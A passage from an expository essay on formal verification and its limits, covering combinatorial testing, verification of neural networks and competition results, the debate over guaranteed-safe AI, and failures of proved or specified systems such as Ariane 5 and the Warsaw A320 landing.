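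Manufacturers who sell one program in many versions can use the same idea to verify all the versions at once. They write the options as variables in a formula, together with the rules about which options a customer may combine. One rule might be that the high-energy mode requires either a thick filter or a short exposure. A solver then searches for a permitted combination that breaks the dose limit. It analyses the code that the versions share only once. It can also handle the rules piece by piece if most of them concern only a few neighbouring options, but if the rules are densely interconnected, it may have to try an enormous number of combinations.

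Abstraction is another way to avoid listing every combination of settings. If the settings affect the dose only through the total strength of the beam, the engineer can first prove that no settings give a strength above some number b, and then that every strength up to b is safe. The second proof doesn't involve the individual settings. The method fails when no short summary of the settings contains enough information to prove safety. A summary that leaves out too much produces false alarms, in which the model reaches a dangerous state that no real combination of settings would produce.

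### Any number of components

Hospitals that offer proton therapy often have one accelerator that serves several rooms but can send the beam to only one at a time. Suppose the rooms' control computers form a ring and pass around a token, a message that gives its holder permission to use the beam. A manufacturer who sells this system to hospitals of every size wants a proof that holds for any number of rooms. With four rooms, or 40, the system has finitely many states, and a search can in principle check them all, but no finite number of searches can cover every possible number of rooms.

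In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can do this for all systems of this general kind. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza 2014) sketches a proof of this kind using a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols in the cells of a tape. Each component imitates one cell by storing its symbol, whether the machine's reading head is there and, if so, the machine's state. Neighbouring components exchange messages as the head moves. If the machine reaches its final state, it has used only a finite number N of cells, so a system of N components will reach that state too. If the machine never reaches it, no system of any size does. An algorithm that could determine whether a system of at least one size reaches that state would again solve Turing's problem.

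As with Rice's theorem, we can still prove properties of some particular systems. The proton centre starts with one token, and every step either leaves it where it is or moves it to the next room. So there is always exactly one token, and at most one room can have the beam. This invariant holds for any number of rooms.

For some classes of system, an algorithm can prove a property for any number of components, because a theorem guarantees that any fault in a large system also appears in one no larger than a fixed size, called the cutoff. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues survey these results in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*. For rings of components that pass a token carrying no other information, the cutoff is between two and five components, depending on the property but not on the program the components run. For components that move when some other component is in a given state,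 the cutoff is two more than the number of states each component has. If each has ten states, checking systems of up to 12 components is enough.

These theorems depend heavily on their conditions. There is no longer a general algorithm if the token in the ring also carries a value that the components can change, even a single bit. There is also none if components may wait both for *some* other component to be in a given state and for *all* others to be. If the manufacturer of the proton system let the token carry the beam's energy from room to room, the cutoff might no longer apply, although the proof that there is only one token would still hold.

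To imitate a tape, components need distinct positions in a line. Esparza surveys systems of anonymous copies that all run the same program with finitely many states. For these systems, an algorithm can decide whether any copy ever reaches a bad state. Because the copies are interchangeable, the algorithm only has to count how many are in each state. It starts with a collection of all the situations that have at least one copy in the bad state, adds the situations that could come one step earlier, and repeats. At each stage, adding more copies to a situation in the collection gives another situation in the collection. A finite list of smallest situations therefore describes the whole collection, and a theorem about such lists guarantees that the search will end.

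An algorithm exists, but on some systems it would take longer to finish than anyone could wait. If the copies communicate by broadcasting to all the others, its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### How many settings cause a failure

If real faults usually involve only a few settings, testers can look for them without trying all 2 × 10⁹⁰ variants. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing, and compared them with earlier studies (*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, 2004). They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the failure depends on two conditions.

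One of the earlier studies examined 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of the 342 that involved software, 109 had records detailed enough to use. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of the flaws in these 109, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions to occur together. In an early version of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, later reported the same maximum of six for thousands of failures.

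A fairly small set of tests can cover every combination of four settings. With 300 on/off settings, there are about 331 million ways to choose four, and each choice has 16 combinations of values, or 5.3 billion in all. Each test covers one combination for every choice of four, or 331 million combinations. A random test misses any particular combination with probability 15/16, so after 347 random tests the expected number of missed combinations is 5.3 billion × (15/16)³⁴⁷, which is just under one. Some set of 347 tests must therefore miss none. The same calculation for combinations of six settings gives a little over 2,000 tests.

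Settings that can take more values need more tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20 inputs with ten values each would need about 20,000 tests to cover every combination of values for any four inputs, out of 10²⁰ possible combinations for all 20. Someone also has to know the correct result of each test.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all combinations of four to six settings as "effectively exhaustive", but also says that they may not find every defect. The evidence for relying on these tests comes from failures that somebody noticed and reported. A fault that appears only when 20 on/off settings have particular values would affect about one in a million random configurations. It could easily be missing from the records, which matters more for a radiotherapy machine than for a web browser.

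The method also depends on testers being able to divide a long range of values into classes that the software handles in the same way. The overflow in the dose check involved only two inputs, but a tester who treated all overdoses as one class could easily have missed it. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their approach may work less well when a failure depends on the order of events, as when a power cut interrupts a treatment session.

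Within these limits, the results are a good reason to test every combination of a few settings, even when there are too many configurations to test them all. The results are less directly useful for proof. Two settings may be enough to trigger a fault, but proving that no such fault exists still requires checking every way that settings can affect one another. How much confidence a number of successful tests can give about rare failures is a statistical question.

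### An argument that safe general AI is impossible

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies these theorems to AGI and concludes that an AI system cannot be both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe.

An alignment property can be defined as the set of functions from inputs to outputs that count as safe behaviour. A verifier has to decide, for any program, whether its function belongs to that set. It must never be wrong, must recognise every safe program and must finish in a reasonable time. By Rice's theorem, no such verifier exists.

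A safety case covers only one system or a stated range of versions, and it allows for some risk. The regulator does not have to recognise every safe system, and can reject one because its developer has no convincing argument that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, though this may take an impossible amount of computation. But he argues that a guarantee must hold for all possible finite hardware, and that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot shows no algorithm can provide one. A developer, however, needs a guarantee only for the hardware the system will run on.

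His argument is more interesting when the system can rewrite itself, because nobody then knows what the next version will be. He proves that if an update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update would change its safety status. He infers that certification can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

A particular program can sometimes be proved safe through every future update, even when no algorithm can do this for every starting program. For example, call a program safe if it answers every whole number 0, 1, 2, ... with a number no greater than 25,000. Each update moves all the answers along by one place, puts a 1 at the front, and turns any answer above 1 into 30,000. A program that always answers 2 is safe now but unsafe after one update. A program that never answers remains unsafe, as the theorem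 also requires. A program that always answers 0 will answer 1, 0, 0, 0, ... after one update and 1, 1, 0, 0, ... after two. Its behaviour changes at every update, but updating answers that are all 0 or 1 produces only 0s and 1s, so by induction every future version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita could answer that this program is not intelligent, and that he means systems that can change themselves without restriction. His result would then apply to systems whose developers place no limits on updates, and a regulator would have little reason to accept a safety case from those developers. He acknowledges that restricting updates can keep the theorem from applying, though the system loses some ability to improve itself. He also acknowledges that his results do not show any particular system to be unsafe.

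A certificate for one version of a system does not automatically apply to the next, so each change is a good reason to ask for a new safety argument. Tests alone are not enough, because for any finite set of tests there is a program that passes them all and fails elsewhere. Neither of these limits makes a proof about a particular system impossible.

Proof becomes impractical when many parameters change one another's effects and nobody can find a grouping, a summary or an invariant that covers the combinations together. A large number of parameters does not by itself prevent proof. The learned weights of a large neural network are a difficult case because there may be billions of them and a single output can depend on a great many at once.

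## Proof and the learned weights of neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusts little by little until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and usually nobody knows what most of them do. The programmers who repaired the dose check could explain why dividing kept the dose within its limit, and their explanation became the proof. A network comes with no such explanation, so a verification tool has to work from the weights alone.

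### A network with two inputs

Most of the networks that researchers have verified consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number u, then outputs ReLU(u), the larger of u and 0. The units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

The usual question about such a network is whether, for every input in some region, the output stays in some set. For example, take the network

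y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that y is never negative.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives −1 ≤ y ≤ 2, which doesn't settle whether y can be negative. For y to equal −1, the inputs would need a sum of 0 and a difference of 1, which is impossible in this region. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it bounds the sum and the difference separately.

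A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so that the bounds still depend on the inputs. When u is between −1 and 1, ReLU(u) is never above the line (u + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. The first unit needs no approximation, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2,

which is at least −1/2. This is an improvement, but it is not yet a proof.

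Two cases complete the proof. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is not negative. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also not negative.

There were two cases because only the second unit could be either on or off in this region. With k undecided units there may be 2ᵏ cases. The leading tools therefore combine splitting with linear bounds, in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute the bounds, split one undecided unit if the bounds are too weak, and compute them again in each half, where other units often turn out to be decided. They drop any half in which the property already holds.

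### How hard the question is

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a property of this kind is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as the problem SAT solvers work on.

We can see why by turning a logical formula into a network. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For a condition such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", we add a unit that computes ReLU(b − a − c). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. To rule out values in between, we also add the term a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input a, which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere between.

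The sum of all these terms, y, is never negative, and it reaches 0 only if some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition. A tool that could always decide quickly whether y stays above 0 could therefore solve every such formula quickly, and no known method can do that.

Trained networks could be much easier to verify than networks that encode logical formulas. How much easier is a question for experiments.

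### Advice for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tried their tool, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. The 45 networks that approximated this table needed less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs for the distance to the other aircraft and the two aircraft's directions and speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn.

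Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. A proof could involve as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, the same number as for the 300 shutters. Reluplex avoided most of them by letting a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, correcting the violations one by one, and splitting into cases only for the units it had to correct repeatedly.

An aviation engineer would recognise the properties the team checked. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

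These networks are still a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026 the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a network and a property, and three tools solved them all. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure doesn't always mean dangerous advice, since some properties concern only the scores behind the advice, but each failure comes with a specific situation that engineers can examine.

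ACAS Xu suits this kind of proof because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and coming closer" as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Showing that the aircraft will not collide would also require a model of how they fly and respond to the advice.

### What the tools solved in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and thirteen competed in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

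The rate is high partly because almost a third of the problems concern very small networks that classify sentences. Results for separate groups of problems are more informative:

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
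| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the largest network but left 77 of 200 unsolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. As with the settings of an ordinary program, the number of weights is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, and a change that small probably leaves most units decided.

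Transformers are hard to verify for a different reason. In a ReLU network, once every unit is known to be on or off, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A transformer also multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, so its output stays curved even when the on/off state of every unit is known. Interval arithmetic can overestimate such products. When x is between 0 and 1, it gives x(1 − x) a maximum of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the range in half lowers the bound to 0.5, and more splits bring it closer to 0.25, but in a large network these errors build up from layer to layer.

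One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These results may be correct, but they call for caution because the problems' designers had removed most of the ones with counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would rarely be caught. Ladner and colleagues also counted ten wrong or unsupported answers from ACT on other problems.

The tools therefore belong in the trusted base. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong answers, and even the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second and gave no wrong answers in the main track. The competition doesn't require a tool to output a proof that a small independent checker could confirm, as Lean and Rocq do for ordinary mathematics, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

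### From image classifiers to language models

Developers who release a language model's weights also disclose its size. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, has 671 billion weights. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

The nearest thing to a result on a language model concerns the small version of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking whether the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. At one size of change, the method certified 54 per cent of 50 samples.

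These certificates are weaker than proofs. The method multiplies an estimate of its own error by a safety factor, and the researchers then look for mistakes with random samples and deliberate attacks. A factor of 2 eliminated the mistakes they found but reduced the share of certified samples from 54 to 40 per cent. The certificates cover changes so small that they probably never turn one word into another, so a certificate for one prompt is unlikely to cover even a slight rewording.

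A certificate of this kind also covers only one word of output. The model has to run at least 500 times to write a 500-word answer, and each run depends on the words it has already produced. A proof about whole answers would have to cover every way the text could develop.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its neural network recognises every pedestrian in its camera images. The specification would require the network to output "pedestrian" for every image that shows one. But the network receives each image as a list of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that identifies which lists show a pedestrian. If the carmaker had such a formula, it could use that instead of the network.

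*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, calls these semantic properties and notes that formal verification often cannot deal with them. "Harmful answer" is probably even harder to define than "pedestrian". People disagree about which answers are harmful, and the same answer about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else.

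Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead. They take a photograph x₀ that a person has labelled c, and try to prove that the network scores c above every other label for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For the vision transformers in the competition, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Checking robustness can reveal weaknesses. One of the traffic sign classifiers labels 96 per cent of German test images correctly, but none of the tools proved a robustness property for any of the three classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 problems.

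A proof of robustness, however, does not prove that the network recognises pedestrians. A second photograph of the same person, taken a moment later, will usually differ from the first by much more than one step in many pixels, so the proof doesn't cover it. The workshop report makes a similar criticism, that real images change because of rain, fog or alterations to the scene. A robust network can also be useless, since one that answers "road clear" to every image is robust around every photograph of an empty road.

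The same substitution happens with language. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers took known questions of this kind, introduced typing errors, swapped words and had a language model paraphrase them. Another network turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The tools then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all the versions of a question.

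The property failed in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these failures may be harmless, since a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where even a successful proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 weights, and not the much larger network that turned the sentences into numbers.

Some researchers use a second network to describe the possible inputs. In one group of problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The goal is to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, which is much closer to a driver's concerns than a property of pixels. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved this in eight of 21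 problems and refuted it in 12. The proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce, so someone would still have to show that real roads look like those images.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests applying formal proofs to the software that acts on a neural network's output, rather than to the network itself. The network would produce a report of the objects it detects, with their positions and its uncertainty about them. It is easy to specify, for example, that a car must brake when the report contains a pedestrian less than 20 metres ahead. Evidence that the reports are accurate would have to come from tests and from monitoring the network in operation.

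### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only way to keep very capable AI under control. In their scheme, an AI system would have to supply a proof that its code meets a safety specification, and the hardware would not run code without one.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a *world model* that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. The argument for the radiotherapy machine has a similar structure, with the delivery claim in place of the world model.

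In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintained the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, accepts that formal methods are useful but thinks their supporters claim too much for them. His first objection is that nobody can reason formally about model weights, because even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The competition results suggest that he is right about language models but that size is only part of the reason, since a tool that could handle a trillion weights would still need a specification.

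He adds that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This goes too far, because a tool can allow for rounding. The makers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say their tool does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. But many tools assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues had to create a separate category for counterexamples that break a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

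Omohundro's general answer to objections about difficulty is that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be provable. As with Rice's theorem, a problem can be intractable in general but easy for the right kind of system.

Neural networks provide some evidence for this. In the example with two inputs, the first unit was always on. We could replace it with 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) without changing the network's output for any permitted input. The network would then have three undecided units instead of one, so a tool might have to consider eight cases instead of two. A program called Relusplitter makes changes of this kind to produce harder problems for the competition. Designers can also do the opposite and train networks to be easy to verify.

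Such training makes networks less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen contributed some of the best networks of this kind to the competition. One of them correctly labels 83.5 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, whereas ordinary classifiers get well over 95 per cent right. For 66 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network gives the right label and keeps it when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. Another network labels 57 per cent of the images correctly, and the label could be proved right for changes of up to 8/255 on 35 per cent of them all.

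A wider version of the first network labels 85.4 per cent of images correctly, but the tool proved robustness for only 60 per cent. The tool ran out of time on 14 per cent of the images, compared with 7 per cent for the narrower network. The wider network may therefore be just as robust but harder to verify. Designing networks for proof helps, but nobody has published a competitive language model designed this way.

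The proofs of ordinary software in 2026 support Omohundro on a different point. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and he thought this would make many safety uses possible. AI agents have since proved properties of open-source libraries and of Signal's encryption code. But those proofs concerned code written by people, whose reasons an AI model could often reconstruct, and not learned weights. The same methods could prove that the program running a network does all its arithmetic correctly, but the network could still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow.

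AI might also find proofs about weights that people would miss, perhaps by discovering that a large group of units computes something simple. The 2026 proofs are only weak evidence for this, because nobody knows whether such simple descriptions exist for most of a large network.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that somebody would still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the effort identifying particular threats and asking why they would or would not be a problem. Andrew Dickson similarly argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers have built dependable models based on it.

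The fundamental laws help less than one might hope, though Omohundro may well be right about them, because nobody can calculate from particle physics how a new drug will affect a patient. Engineers have separate models for fluids, metals and circuits, and each relies on measurements and works only within certain limits. Moving the problem from the AI system to the world model is still worthwhile if the model is easier to check. Physicists can test a model of a radiation beam in a tank of water, but no comparable test exists for a model of everything that a general-purpose AI system might affect.

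The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. According to Hatfield-Dodds, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring these machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the material in human cells does. The figure is rhetorical, but he is right that nobody can currently prove a sequence harmless. A machine could prove the weaker statement that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. This would be useful, but like local robustness, it only protects close to known examples.

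Another proposal is to use AI to write verified software tools instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but doubts that such tools can replace machine learning at the tasks it does best. He also thinks a ban on agents would not last, because anyone can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by adding a simple loop that carries them out. Both points are persuasive. In support of the first, nobody has written conventional software that recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does.

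Omohundro's aim is narrower than some of his critics assumed. When asked whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he answered that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware, from attacks by AI. He also wants trusted systems to check proofs that come with an untrusted AI's code or designs.

The 2026 proofs make this narrower aim much more realistic, at least for software. A hospital could accept a dose-checking program from an AI system it does not trust if the program came with a valid proof that it never permits more than 2.5 gray. If the same AI system marked the edges of a tumour on a scan, the hospital would not know what proof to ask for.

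## Why a proved program can still be unsafe

Suppose a hospital has a proof for every program in its radiotherapy machine. Each proof shows that the program never permits a dose above 2.5 gray, but only if certain assumptions are all true. These assumptions concern the patient's data, the surrounding software, the processor and the staff, and nobody can derive them from the code. Even if they all hold, 2.5 gray may be the wrong limit for a particular patient.

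### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, then broke up and exploded. The failure began with a number too large to fit in 16 bits, as in the faulty dose check.

The rocket measured its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit's software came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One function aligned the sensors before lift-off and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this allowed the countdown to restart quickly if someone halted it in its last seconds, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

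According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers identified seven variables that might overflow when converted to an integer. To limit the load on the computer, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of these three depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. The variable exceeded 32,767, and the conversion failed.

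The variable stayed at or below 32,767 on every flight path that Ariane 4 could follow in those 40 seconds. A proof of this would still be valid today, but it would not cover Ariane 5, which followed a path that Ariane 4 could not.

An attempt at a proof might still have prevented the accident. To prove that the conversion never overflows, an engineer needs an upper limit on the velocity, which the code doesn't contain. The engineer would have had to write the limit down as an assumption, and a colleague could have compared it with the new flight path. Instead, the reasoning was hard to find in a large body of documents, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check it. The companies involved had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

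The specification also wrongly required the unit to shut down its processor after any error. The designers had expected only random hardware faults, which a backup could handle, but the backup was identical and had just failed in the same way. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. Nothing needed the overflowed number after lift-off, so the rocket might have flown on if the software had ignored the error. The supplier had built the unit as specified, so a proof that it shuts down after every error would have succeeded.

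### A landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 has thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand after a reverser deployed in flight. The A320's software therefore blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground, which it has to infer from sensors. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

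- The reversers needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing gear, enough to compress its shock absorber.
- The spoilers needed either the same load or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached faster than usual and banked slightly to the right. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left one made firm contact nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The wheels were also aquaplaning, or sliding on a layer of water, probably from the start.

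To prevent deployment in flight, the software's sensor condition must be true only when the aircraft is on the ground. To stop the aircraft, the condition must also be true whenever the aircraft is on the ground. At Warsaw the software met the first requirement but not the second. For nine seconds the aircraft rolled along the runway on the wheels of one side while the condition was false. The software followed its specification, which mentioned only the sensor condition, so proving the code correct would not have revealed the problem. The pilots had no way to override the software.

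The delay probably mattered a great deal. At first contact, the aircraft was moving at 87.5 metres per second and had 2,030 metres of runway left. It later slowed by about 2.1 metres per second every second. If it had braked at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped in about 1,820 metres (87.5² ÷ (2 × 2.1)). This is a rough estimate, since the wings were still carrying some of the weight.

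Even so, the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the design had also affected the crew's actions. The tailwind was well over the permitted 10 knots, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission asked Airbus to consider letting pilots use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, whatever the sensors indicate.

### Bugs in verified systems

The software in these two accidents had no formal proof, so the accidents only suggest what a proof could have missed. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent.

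The researchers read the code and documentation, wrote tests, and ran a tool that duplicated network messages, changed their order and interrupted writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs in all, and 11 were in the shim, the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. Two were in specifications and three in the tools around the verifier.

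In more than eight months, the researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Protocols are notoriously hard to program, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study did not cover the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier.

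Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece, but a network can deliver it in several, and a partial request crashed the server. Verdi also erased the old copy of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them.

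One crash happened inside code generated from a verified program. A function called itself once for every missing log entry and ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not include this memory limit, just as the first proof of the dose check did not include the 16-bit limit.

The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification, which showed that the specification was incomplete. If a bank had used this version, a customer who sent a payment request twice because the network was slow might have paid twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, and that their definition of correctness did not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to say so. The two teams still disagreed about what a user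 would expect from the proof, although they agreed on what it established.

Negative testing means breaking a program on purpose to see whether its proof still succeeds. DeepMind did something similar when it restored two old bugs to Signal's code. Each altered program needs a new proof attempt, so this test becomes more practical as proofs become easier to produce.

### When AI writes the specification

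In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give examples of what can go wrong when AI writes the specification or the model as well as the proof. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing such mistakes.

When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database, it returned essentially the published description of the algorithm Etcd uses, which had little to do with Etcd's own code. Leading AI models got the syntax of formal models almost entirely right, but scored only about 46 per cent on agreement with the real program. A proof about one of these formal models could be valid and still miss a bug in the database. The Signal proof avoided this problem because it was about the compiled program.

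Another example is the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45.) An AI tool translated the claim into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable. Similarly, if a specification for the radiotherapy machine covered only dose rates both above 300 and below 200, every program would satisfy it. A reviewer can catch this mistake by asking for one realistic set of settings that meets all the assumptions.

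### Broken hardware and unexpected use

A proved program can also be unsafe because a hardware fault can change a number in memory. Suppose the running total of the dose pulses has reached 24,000 of the permitted 25,000 units when a stray particle flips the bit worth 16,384. The stored total falls to 7,616, and the machine keeps firing until the total is back near 25,000. The patient receives about 41,400 units, or 4.1 gray. The proof shows that every step of the program preserves the invariant, but it doesn't cover changes to memory made by something other than the program.

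In the Belgian election of 2003, a candidate in Schaerbeek received 4,096 votes too many. Investigators found no fault in the software and concluded that a bit had probably flipped, since the excess was exactly 2¹². Memory with error correction can repair a single flipped bit, but then the proof depends on an assumption about how many bits flip at once.

People can also use a program in ways its designers did not expect. In Panama in 2000 and 2001, hospital staff gave 28 cancer patients too much radiation, and several died from it. The staff planned treatments with a program that accepted at most four shielding blocks, which protect healthy tissue. Doctors wanted to use a fifth, so the staff began entering several blocks as a single outline. For some of these outlines, the program computed treatment times about twice as long as they should have been, and it gave no warning.

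Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, attributes the overdoses to poorly engineered software. If the specification had covered only blocks entered in the intended way, a proved program could have made the same error. A better specification would cover every outline the program accepts, so the program would have to compute the right treatment time for unusual outlines or reject them.

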